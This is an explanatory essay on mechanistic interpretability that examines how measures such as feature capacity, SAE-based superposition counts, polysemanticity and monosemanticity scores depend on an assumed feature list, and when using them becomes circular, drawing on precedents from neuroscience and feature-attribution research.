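# Interpretability metrics that assume the features they are meant to find

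## What the measures take for granted, and when that becomes circular

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called its activation. In a language model, each layer produces one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers try to explain the network's behaviour by finding recognisable properties in these vectors, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. They call these properties features and have built numerical measures on them. Some measure how much room a layer gives each feature, or how exclusively a unit responds to one feature. Others measure how accurately a classifier can read a feature from the activation, or how much of the activation a set of features can reconstruct.

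All of these measures need a list of features, or a rule for producing one, before they can give a score. Nobody has the true list for a large language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that the field therefore relies on proxies. A score then depends on both the network and the list, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

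### Activations, features and feature lists

The word "feature" causes some of the trouble. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the part of the network that encodes the property. Philosophers call the property the content of a representation and the part its vehicle. A geometric score describes only the vehicle, so researchers who use it to support a claim about the Golden Gate Bridge need separate evidence that the vehicle has that content.

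The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Researchers often explain this by superposition, in which a network stores features along overlapping directions in activation space. A layer with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores more features than that, some must overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. The network can work despite this interference as long as few features are present at once.

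*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives two small cases that show how much depends on knowing the feature directions. In the first, two features lie at right angles to each other but are turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't overlap and a rotation restores the original code, so polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. In the second, a layer has a single dimension, and one feature pushes its value to +1 while the other pushes it to −1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes mistakes only when both occur together, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare. The best linear decoder, however, never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature. In both cases the reader knows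 the features beforehand, and Shi and colleagues state that their definitions of superposition assume this knowledge. They point out that one can inspect the directions in a toy model, but in a trained network one has to assume a relation between properties and activations and then estimate the directions.

The relation that most researchers suppose is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation x is approximately a sum of feature directions w_j, each scaled by the strength f_j of its feature on that input:

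x ≈ Σ f_j w_j

The assumption that an activation is the sum of its feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value, is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that each feature can be read off along some direction. For example, suppose a point in a plane lies one unit east and one unit north of the origin. Projecting it onto the directions east, north and north-east gives readings of 1, 1 and about 1.41, all of them correct. But multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the three results gives a point two units east and two units north, twice as far from the origin as the original point.

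A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for producing a feature list when nobody has one. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength z_j for each of its units, or latents, leaving most of them at zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction d_j and adds up the results, so that, apart from a constant offset,

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j

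Researchers train the SAE to keep reconstruction error small with few active latents, and they call the resulting directions a dictionary. Training does not guarantee that the d_j match the w_j, even though the formula has the same form as the hypothesis above it. The encoder's design also restricts the outcome. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), some SAEs suit features that a flat boundary can separate, others suit features that differ by angle and have the same intrinsic dimensionality, and each kind can miss features that do not fit.

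### Presupposing and being circular

A measurement can rest on an assumption and still be sound. Suppose a researcher computes the average overlap among ten thousand directions and reports that, if these are the features, the score is s. A colleague with a different list gets a different number, and both are right because each result is conditional on its list. The problem arises when the first researcher cites s as evidence that the ten thousand directions are the features. That inference is good only if a wrong list would probably have produced a worse score.

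A score is circular when it would have been about as good even if the assumption it supports were false. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines circularity similarly, as when a model is almost certain to pass its test and the researcher then treats the pass as a reason to believe the model. Rubinov connects this to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's work on severe testing, which holds that data from a test are not evidence for a claim if the test was very unlikely to expose a flaw in it. A circular result may still be true, but passing the test is not evidence that it is.

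Whether a score is circular in this sense depends on how it is used. An engineer can use reconstruction error to measure how much information a compressed activation loses without any circularity. The same figure becomes circular when it is used to argue that the SAE has found the network's real features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this gap for SAEs in *Position*. They say the evidence supports the existence of a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well, but people want to claim that the latents correspond to a unique set of concepts.

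### Four routes to a circular score

A metric assumes its features most directly when its formula takes the feature list as an input. Feature capacity, the share of a dimension that each feature occupies, can be computed for any set of nonzero vectors, including random ones, and always lies between 0 and 1. A value in that range is therefore not evidence that the feature list is correct.

A measure can also be circular when it scores a method on what the method was trained to optimize. The standard example is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that a reconstruction reproduces. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the SAE's training loss includes the squared error between an activation and its reconstruction, and explained variance is one minus the ratio of that error to the total variance. A high value therefore shows that training succeeded, but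 it is little evidence that the network uses the learned directions, since any full set of perpendicular axes, used all at once, reconstructs every activation exactly. Requiring sparsity, so that only a few directions are used at a time, rules out this trivial solution, but training rewards sparsity too, so scoring it is circular in the same way.

Labels cause the same problem when they both select the units and grade them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a test on 61 labelled classification tasks, in which the researchers fitted a one-variable classifier to each latent and recorded the best loss. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) ranks latents by their effect on a probe, a classifier trained to read a named concept from activations, and some later benchmark scores then measure how much removing the chosen latents damages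 such a probe. With thousands of latents to choose from, one will often suit the labels by luck. The 61-task test is only partly circular, because the researchers also compared the latents with the raw coordinates of the activation, and the latents did better when they could have done worse. Even so, an SAE usually has more latents than the activation has coordinates, and so more chances of a lucky match.

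Finally, researchers may generate the test data by assuming the hypothesis at issue. The SynthSAEBench data consist of artificial activations in 768 dimensions, each a sum of a few directions from a known list of 16,384. The linear representation hypothesis holds there by construction, so an SAE's success in recovering the list is not evidence that the hypothesis holds in real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead claim that their benchmark can rule out weak designs, because an SAE design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. This is a fair use of the data, and the test is demanding, since none of the designs they tried scored perfectly.

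In practice, the routes overlap. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), researchers in the field usually hypothesize superposition, train an SAE to undo it, and then check how well the SAE's directions line up with known or probed ones. The SAE returns directions even if the hypothesis is wrong. If the reference directions come from probes, they also depend on an assumption of linearity, so the final check may contain the same error it is meant to detect.

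### Precedents in neuroscience and explainable AI

Brain researchers met this problem earlier, in a form that is easier to see. A functional MRI scan records activity in about 100,000 small volumes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers normally pick out an interesting subset before analysing it closely. In 2009, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* against "double dipping", or using the same data to choose the voxels and to test them. They reviewed all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals had published in 2008 and found that 57 (42%) contained at least one such analysis. Another 20 gave too little detail to judge.

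Their demonstration used real scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgement tasks. The team used all the scanning runs to choose voxels that differed between conditions, then split the runs, half for training a decoder and half for testing it. The decoder identified both the object category and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the team chose the voxels without looking at the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for object category fell to about 75% and remained significant, while the task could no longer be decoded. The flawed procedure had therefore exaggerated one finding and produced a spurious one, and the two had looked equally convincing.

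Kriegeskorte and his co-authors recommend using independent data for the final test, or a selection rule that is statistically independent of the result. This advice carries over to latents chosen with labels, since researchers can choose them on one set of examples and grade them on another. It helps much less with the other routes. An SAE's explained variance on fresh text shows whether the dictionary generalises, but a dictionary of the wrong directions can generalise too. Rubinov distinguishes circular analysis of noise, the target of the 2009 paper, which produces findings that fail to replicate, from circular analysis of knowledge. Findings of the second kind replicate but only restate something already known, because the researcher compared the new idea with too weak an alternative. Rubinov estimates that this second problem affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience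 over a decade. The remedy is to compare the new idea with an alternative that includes everything already known and lacks only that idea.

Within AI, work on feature attribution produced a sharper version of the argument. In this work, a "feature" is a part of the input, such as a word, and an explanation ranks the words by their importance to a prediction. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, examined the metrics used to grade these rankings. One of them, comprehensiveness, removes words in order of claimed importance and averages the resulting drop in the model's prediction. An attribution method can compute this score itself, so it can search directly for the ranking that scores best. Zhou and Shah ran such a search on a sentiment classifier and reached 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the established methods they tried.

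From this they derive what they call a definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines an explanation method, the one that maximises it, and any method defines a metric, closeness to that method's own output, on which it comes first. They say that defending a method with the metric derived from it would be a "seemingly unjustifiable circular logic". Scoring an SAE on reconstruction comes close to this, because the SAE was trained to optimise reconstruction.

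Zhou and Shah's experiments support optimisation more than this may suggest. The search-based rankings did well on most of the related metrics that the search had not targeted, and Zhou and Shah recommend the method to practitioners. Results were more mixed in tests using what they call privileged information, here the knowledge of which words the model had to rely on, which was withheld from the explanation methods. To create these tests, they randomised the labels of the training texts, altered the texts so that certain words gave the new label away, and retrained the model. The search method was perfect when the clue was a single added word. When the clues were small substitutions scattered through the text, it found 60% of them, while SHAP, an older method, found 65%. The search could not optimise for the correct answer because it had no access to it, so this test could reveal the method's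 weaknesses.

Drawing on neuroscience, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* from the principle that every inference about a mechanism depends on how the researcher measured it. They also argue that researchers should treat the explanatory object, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers tend instead to use a method built to find features, find some, and conclude that the network is organised in features. In the prefrontal cortex, one can still decode task variables from the population after excluding every neuron that is individually selective for them, so a study confined to selective neurons would miss much of the organisation. But some single units in artificial networks are interpretable and do affect behaviour when researchers manipulate them. Hu and colleagues suggest checking a finding against evidence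 from a neighbouring level. After finding a selective unit, for example, one can test whether the computation also survives in the wider population.

### The case for measuring with assumptions

All measures rest on assumptions, so having them does not make a measure bad. To check that the liquid in a thermometer expands evenly with temperature, one needs to know the temperature, which takes a thermometer. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, call this the problem of coordination and argue that physical and sensory measurements both face it. They say scientists deal with it by "epistemic iteration", starting from an imperfect standard, using it to learn more, and going back to correct it. Interpretability is at an early stage of such a process, and one could fairly ask critics to be patient.

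The patience is reasonable only while some result could force a correction. The philosopher Clark Glymour formalized this idea in 1980 as bootstrap confirmation. A scientist may use a theory to draw support for one of its own hypotheses from the data, provided that different data would have counted against the hypothesis. Żytkow (1986) recounts that David Christensen soon found cases that satisfied Glymour's definition but seemed highly counterintuitive as confirmation, and that Glymour added a condition in 1983 to exclude them. In practice, if the assumption behind a score is wrong, a bad result has to be a realistic possibility, not just a logical one.

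In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show how researchers can test their own presupposition. They postulate a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis and prove that it implies a unique set of features, but concede that the proof is not evidence that such features exist. They then derive predictions that contradict common opinion in the field, including that SAEs trained on different data should share many features. Across pairs drawn from five datasets, 26 to 59% of the features matched, compared with mostly 0% and never more than 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions. A low overlap would have been evidence against the theory, but how much the high overlap supports it depends on what rival theories predict, and principal component analysis is only one point of comparison.

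*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists both SAEs and probing as "Maybe" under falsifiability in its table of scientific standards. That seems about right, because the same SAE can be used to support either falsifiable or unfalsifiable claims.

Williams and colleagues offer a different defence by questioning whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules without asking which of these is the real one, and a feature list might likewise suit one purpose and not another. On this view, researchers don't need to prove that a dictionary is correct, but they also give up the claim that it contains the network's own features. They have to show instead that the list helps them explain, predict or change what the network does, which a good reconstruction score does not establish.

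## Capacity and superposition measures

Anyone can work out feature capacity by hand for a short list of features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use it to study how a network divides a limited number of dimensions among the features it could represent. If w_i is the direction of feature i, with its length included, the capacity of that feature is

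C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The sum runs over every feature on the list, including i. If w_i is perpendicular to all the other directions, only its own term remains and C_i = 1, so the feature has a whole dimension to itself. Overlap with other directions makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions get 1/2 each, and a direction of length zero gets 0 by convention. The capacities add up to at most the rank of W, the matrix whose columns are the directions, so the total never exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer.

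If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, C_i is also the squared correlation between feature i's true strength and an estimate of it. Multiplying the feature strengths by W gives the activation, and multiplying the activation by the transpose of W gives the estimates. Scherlis and colleagues note that the transpose is not always the best way to read the features back, so a low capacity does not show that the network has lost a feature.

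Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had already used the same quantity, which they called feature dimensionality and wrote as |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)², where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one. Shi and colleagues show that multiplying top and bottom by |w_i|² turns this formula into the other one. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent 400 artificial features in 30 dimensions and found that the scores clustered at a few simple fractions. Features in opposite pairs scored 1/2, those in triangles 2/3, and those in tetrahedra 3/4.

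This finding is not circular, because the experimenters had made the features themselves, each one a coordinate of the input, and the scores could have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the list of features still caused some trouble when features were active most of the time. In that case, nothing distinguishes the original coordinates from rotated ones, and the network stores arbitrary mixtures of them. Elhage and colleagues believe this is why they saw no cluster of scores at 1, where features with their own dimension should be. To count features in that regime, they used the total squared length of the directions, which does not depend on the choice of axes.

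Scherlis and colleagues used capacity to explain which features share dimensions. Their network must output a weighted sum of squared inputs, with fewer neurons than inputs, and the weights set the importance of each feature. The loss falls as any feature gains capacity, so the best network divides capacity so that a little more would lower the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. The most important features get a full dimension and the least important get none. Features of middling importance share dimensions if the features' kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large, is above 3. When kurtosis is below 3, every feature gets either a full dimension or none. Networks trained with six features and three neurons followed the predicted pattern.

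All of this relies on defining feature i as input dimension i. Scherlis and colleagues expect the definition to hold for any layer of a deeper network, but applying it there would require knowing the features entering that layer. In an online thread under the heading *Redwood Research*, the lab where several of the team worked, a reader asked whether changing the training loss could make models more monosemantic. Co-author Kshitij Sachan answered that they had no "generic technique to define capacity across different architectures and loss functions". The reader suggested that this was because one has to know the particular features before one can compute the benefit of giving them capacity.

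### The same activations under two lists

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when a text is in French, the second is 1 when it mentions a dog, and each is 0 otherwise. The feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has capacity 1. Rotating these directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic but doesn't change the dot products between the directions, so both capacities stay at 1.

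The same activations can also be described with three features: French without a dog, a dog without French, and both together. The third feature has direction (1, 1)/√2 and strength √2 when it is on. This list rebuilds all four possible activations exactly, as the first list did. For the first feature, the squared dot products are 1, 0 and 1/2, so its capacity is 1/1.5, or 2/3. The second feature also has capacity 2/3, and the third has 1/2. The network hasn't changed, but it now appears to store three overlapping features in two dimensions.

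Either list can be justified. A French text about a dog needs two active features on the first list and only one on the second, so a method that rewards sparsity will favor the second. A method that selects for independent features will favor the first, provided that French and dogs occur independently, because the three features on the second list exclude one another. Scherlis and colleagues rely on independence, saying that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic when it mixes input features that are independent and do not interact. That condition seldom holds outside toy models, and a later layer might well use French texts about dogs as a separate category. Choosing between the lists requires evidence about what the network does with the activation, which capacity does not provide.

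Capacity also depends on the lengths of the directions. If the researcher codes "both together" as 0 or 1 instead of 0 or √2, its direction becomes (1, 1) and the capacities change to 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, so "both together" goes from having the least capacity to having the most. In the statistical reading, requiring every feature to have variance one fixes the lengths. Someone computing capacity from an SAE's dictionary has to choose the lengths deliberately, because many SAEs scale every decoder direction to length one regardless of how strongly the latent fires.

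Scherlis and colleagues also give an alternative definition, in which a feature's capacity is the squared length of its direction after the activation space has been stretched until the directions are spread evenly. With unit-length directions, the three features in the French-and-dog list have capacities of 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2. These capacities always add up to the rank of W, so the total is the same for every list that spans the layer. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which definition will be more useful in realistic models.

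The original total is hardly more informative for a long list. Two random directions of length one in 768 dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/768. In a list of 16,384 such directions, each has a denominator of about 22.3 and a capacity of about 0.045. The capacities add up to about 734 out of a possible 768, or 96%, so a dictionary with that total scores no better than random directions.

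A language model's vocabulary is a ready-made list of features, with the advantage of being the same for everyone. Liu and colleagues (2025) treated tokens as the features and measured the overlaps in the final layer of language models, which has one direction per token. In their theory, the squared overlap between evenly spread directions averages 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the loss falls in proportion to it. When they fitted open-weight models, they found that loss was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues, who review this work, think the measurements support an interpretation of the final layer only and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

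### Packing degree and the seven capacities

Capacity describes how directions are arranged, but not whether a decoder can recover the features. Shi and colleagues propose a second measure, the packing degree, that requires features to both overlap and be recoverable. The user chooses a type of decoder and a tolerance ε, then finds the largest set of features in which each one overlaps at least one other and a single decoder of that type recovers at least a share 1 − ε of every feature's variance. The packing degree is the size of that set divided by the number of dimensions, or 0 if no set qualifies. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions, which is impossible with perpendicular directions. The choice of decoder alone can change the result substantially. For the two features that share one dimension with opposite signs, the packing degree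 is 2 with a suitable nonlinear decoder and 0 with a linear one at any tolerance below 1/2.

This measure is more demanding than capacity because a decoder must recover the features, but it depends just as much on the list of features. With the two-feature description of the French-and-dog layer, the directions do not overlap, so the packing degree is 0. With the three-feature description, every direction overlaps another, and a flexible decoder can recover all three features without error because the four activations are all different. The packing degree is then 3/2. Shi and colleagues nevertheless treat the packing degree of a trained layer as an open question.

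Some disputes about how much a layer can hold arise because researchers use "capacity" for different quantities. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven. In the table below, d is the number of features, m the number of dimensions and k the number of features active at once.

| Quantity | What it describes | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio | Features per dimension, d/m | The length of the list |
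| Feature capacity | The share of a dimension that each direction occupies | All directions and their lengths |
| Welch bound | The least possible value of the largest overlap between two directions, √((d−m)/(m(d−1))) | d and m, with directions of length one |
| Linear-access width | Dimensions needed for one linear map to read back every allowed input, roughly k² log d | k, a range for the strengths, a tolerated error |
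| Sparse-recovery width | Dimensions that suffice for a decoder that searches for sparse solutions, roughly k log(d/k) | k and a suitable arrangement of directions |
| Information-theoretic capacity | The number of messages the layer can distinguish, at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m | The range R and resolution δ of each coordinate |
| Computational capacity | How many new yes/no features a layer can compute, at most about m²/log m | A family of tasks, with fixed depth and precision |

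Only feature capacity describes a particular set of directions. The ratio d/m depends only on counts, and the other five measures are limits on what a layer could do. For example, the Welch bound shows that among 16,384 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more. This overlap is small, so a layer of this width could keep a long list of directions nearly perpendicular, but the bound does not show whether any trained layer has done so.

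If only a few yes/no features are active at a time, a layer of width m can store a number of them that grows exponentially with m. But a fixed-depth network of width m can compute only about m²/log m pairwise ANDs (outputs that are on when two given inputs are both on) if it must be able to handle any task in a certain family of such ANDs. Showing that a layer has room to store a million features therefore doesn't show that it can compute a million new ones.

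### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, set out to measure superposition without knowing the true features. They train an SAE on a layer's activations, run it over many samples and add up how strongly each latent fires. The share of latent i is

p_i = Σ_s |z_i,s| / Σ_j Σ_s |z_j,s|

where z_i,s is the strength of latent i on sample s. They then compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, and from it the number of "effective features", F = e^H. Dividing by the number of neurons N gives the superposition score ψ = F/N. F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while one latent with 70% of the activity and three with 10% each give about 2.6. The entropy thus keeps rare and weak latents from counting as much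 as common ones.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and ψ above 1 as superposition, but the formula does not support such a strong interpretation. F can be too low, because four independent features need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, even when one accounts for 70% of the activity and F is only 2.6. It can also be too high, as the French-and-dog layer shows. If each property is present in half the texts, independently of the other, the two-feature list gives F = 2 and ψ = 1, exactly at the threshold for superposition. The three-feature list gives F ≈ 2.96 and ψ ≈ 1.48, although two neurons carry the same information without interference. An SAE with a freely trained encoder can produce the three-feature list exactly. Bereska and colleagues reuse the decoder's weights in the encoder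 of their own SAEs, which happens to exclude that solution, so the count also depends on this design choice.

The entropy formula also does not account for which latents fire together, although latents that always do so may be fragments of one feature. The team first tried to detect such dependencies from the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how the SAE's latents vary together. They abandoned this method because, by their account, the matrix has rank at most N, the number of neurons, so a count based on it could never exceed N or reveal superposition. The entropy-based count, F, can exceed N, but it cannot exceed the number of latents, which the researcher chooses. An SAE with four latents per neuron therefore cannot give a ψ above 4.

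To validate the measure, the team trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into 5 neurons at varying sparsity, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on their activations. Superposition scores computed from the SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference scores computed from the toy models' own weights, where the features are known. This is good evidence that the SAEs recovered the relative sizes of the scores in a setting where an older measure, based on squared weights, failed badly. It shows that the SAE step loses little, but it doesn't test whether the entropy formula counts the right thing, and the correlation would still be 0.94 if every SAE-based score were doubled. The toy activations also satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, as the SynthSAEBench data do.

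A second experiment tested whether the count levels off as the dictionary grows. The network had 64 hidden neurons and was trained to compute the parity of four bits in each of three tasks. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the width of the layer. With a sparsity penalty of 0.01, the count kept rising over the whole range. With a penalty of 0.1 or more it levelled off, though at 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues attribute the rise to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature among several latents, and take the plateau as a sign that they are measuring the network's own structure. The plateau makes the choice of dictionary size less arbitrary, but the penalty must still be chosen, and on a network whose features are unknown, it is hard to tell a penalty that prevents splitting from one that merges or drops real features.

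The paper applies the measure to a language model, Pythia-70M, using SAEs that other researchers had trained. These have 32,768 latents for a layer 512 wide. The paper gives two different figures for MLP layer 1, where the count was highest. The text gives 5,600 effective features out of about 21,000 latents that fired, while the caption of the accompanying plot gives 10,000 features, or 20 times the number of neurons. The text also mentions a factor of 20, but 5,600 divided by 512 is about 11. Both figures put the count far above the width of the layer, but a reader would have to recompute it to know by how much.

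Bereska and colleagues rely on comparisons between networks rather than on absolute numbers. They grant that changing the SAE's configuration shifts all the measurements, but argue that networks analysed under one fixed configuration can still be compared. This is reasonable, since a badly calibrated scale can still show which of two parcels is heavier, but it requires the error to be similar for both networks.

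Training SAEs with identical settings on two networks does not guarantee that their feature counts are comparable. SAE training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents. If one network's activations are twice as large as the other's, the squared error is four times as large but the penalty only doubles, so a penalty coefficient of 0.1 acts like 0.05. The parity experiment showed that too weak a penalty can inflate the count. Researchers should therefore rescale both networks' activations to a common size before comparing them, and check that the same network has the higher count across several penalties and dictionary sizes.

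This matters for the paper's main application, the study of adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had proposed that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. If so, training a network to resist them should reduce its superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that after such training F increased up to twofold on two-class image tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, and that wider networks tended to gain features where narrow ones lost them. Random error in the SAEs would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, but a systematic effect of adversarial training on the size or sparsity of activations could still produce part of it.

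The best evidence that the count tracks something real comes from a failed attempt to create superposition in controlled amounts. Bereska and colleagues took transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, including some compiled directly from readable programs, and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. ψ rose to about 1 and stopped, and further compression lowered the count and then ruined performance. The SAEs had 100 latents, so the formula allowed F to exceed the width. The drop in performance is also evidence that doesn't come from the SAE. Bereska and colleagues attribute the absence of superposition to the lack of sparsity in these tasks, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. In another exploratory test, F fell sharply when a network learning modular arithmetic began to generalise, and it correlated at 0.908 with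 the local learning coefficient, a complexity measure that uses no feature list.

### Polysemanticity as a third cost

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, turn the question on the SAE itself and ask how far its latents mix concepts. Rate-distortion theory, which they borrow from the study of data compression, weighs the cost of a message against the error in what the receiver reconstructs. For an SAE, they take the rate to be L0, the average number of active latents, and the distortion to be the squared reconstruction error. They add polysemanticity as a third quantity:

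P = average over latents of (1 − the largest cos² between the latent and any true concept)

P is 0 when each latent aligns with a single concept, and it rises as latents become mixtures of concepts. It does not measure coverage, so a dictionary whose latents all align with the same concept also scores 0.

P assumes a set of true concepts, and its value depends on which concepts are in that set. If the true concepts in the earlier example are French and dog, a dictionary with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 has two pure latents and one mixed latent, and P = 1/6. If "both together" also counts as a true concept, the same dictionary has P = 0. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that polysemanticity is not a function of the SAE alone, and they supply the true concepts by assuming a process that generates the data. In this process, each concept is either on or off, and the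 activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are on.

Their general result is that a stricter limit on P can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion, and may raise them. This follows almost from the definition, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. To identify when a stricter limit does raise the rate or distortion, they add assumptions, including that the concept directions are perpendicular and that each latent is a plain sum of concepts.

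Consider an SAE with two latents, which can be active at once, and three concepts A, B and C with perpendicular directions. The SAE could use its latents for B and C and ignore A, or it could replace the latent for B with one for A and B together. The combined latent removes an error whenever A and B occur together and causes one whenever B occurs without A, so it gives lower reconstruction error exactly when B occurs more often with A than without it. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixed latents can be the best response to the data rather than a failure of training. They also show that an SAE can be polysemantic even when the layer beneath it has no superposition, since perpendicular directions cannot outnumber the layer's dimensions.

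This result is a useful reminder that a sparse, accurate reconstruction may not be a pure one. Simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions showed the same tradeoff without perpendicular directions. The theory is less useful for identifying which latents in a real model are mixed. Two properties that nearly always occur together might be two concepts that the SAE has merged or one concept that the researcher has split. By P, the combined latent would be mixed in the first case and pure in the second.

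Since nobody can compute P for a language model, Mencattini and colleagues use the tradeoff to judge substitutes for it. They compare pairs of SAEs in which one has fewer active latents, less error, or both, and is worse on neither. A faithful measure should usually indicate that this SAE is more polysemantic. They tested nine existing benchmark scores on SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma. With one common SAE design, the score based on automatic labels, in which a language model explains what each latent responds to, indicated the wrong order in 89% of pairs. A probing score did best, with the wrong order in 35% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

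Those figures need some caution because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE within a given budget, while the test compares SAEs that people have trained. An SAE that uses more latents but reconstructs less accurately may be a poor SAE whose latents are also more mixed. A score that ranks it as more polysemantic would then be correct, but the test would count that ranking as a violation.

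## Monosemanticity scores and automatic labels

Calling a unit monosemantic requires some way of deciding which inputs count as the same thing. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) could rely on a known list of artificial features. Its score is a neuron's largest response to any one feature divided by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to four scores 1/4.

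Even this score depends on the list of features. In the layer with one neuron for French and one for dogs, the French neuron scores 1 on the two-feature list. On the three-feature list, it responds at 1 to French without a dog, at 0 to a dog without French and at about 0.71 to both together, so its score drops to 0.59. For real networks, researchers replace the list with a second model's measure of which inputs are alike, a set of human labels, or a description written by a language model.

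### Similarity under a second model

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, count an image unit as monosemantic if the images that activate it resemble one another. To compute their MonoSemanticity score (MS), one first picks a large, varied set of images and passes each through a second network, the encoder, which turns it into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors, s_nm, serves as the similarity of images n and m. One then records the unit's activation on every image and rescales these values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If a_n is the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

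MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

with both sums running over all pairs of different images. The user has to fix the images and the encoder beforehand. Pach and colleagues mostly use DINOv2, a network trained on images alone.

A latent's MS can depend heavily on the encoder. Suppose an encoder describes each image by its colour and its object. Colour accounts for a share w of the vector's squared length, and the object accounts for the rest. The components for different colours are perpendicular, as are those for different objects. One latent fires equally on a red apple, a red bus, a red rose and a red coat. Every pair matches in colour and differs in object, so every similarity is w and the latent's MS is w. A second latent fires on a red, a blue, a green and a white bus, and its MS is 1 − w. If w = 0.9, the red latent scores 0.9 and the bus latent 0.1. If w = 0.1, the scores swap, although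 neither latent has changed and both are easy to describe in one word.

To check their score, MS, against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed 71 online workers the 16 top images for each of two units and asked which set looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 pairs, the majority answer agreed with MS 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. This is good evidence that DINOv2's measure of similarity is close to human judgment, but weaker evidence about what the units mean, because the workers saw only the strongest images and judged resemblance.

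The level of the score depends heavily on the encoder. In an earlier version of the paper, the original neurons in the last layer of CLIP, a model that links images to text, average about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. One SAE on the same layer averages 0.23 and 0.62, so it improves the score about 17-fold with DINOv2 but by less than a third with the smaller CLIP model. The two encoders agreed much better on which of two units was more monosemantic, and their rankings matched the workers' answers about equally well.

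The original neurons also have almost identical scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002 under DINOv2. This is probably because an ordinary neuron is rarely at its minimum, so the rescaling gives most images a substantial weight and the score approaches the average similarity of the whole image set. An SAE latent is zero on most images, so its score depends on only a few of them. Part of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from how the formula treats units that are always somewhat active.

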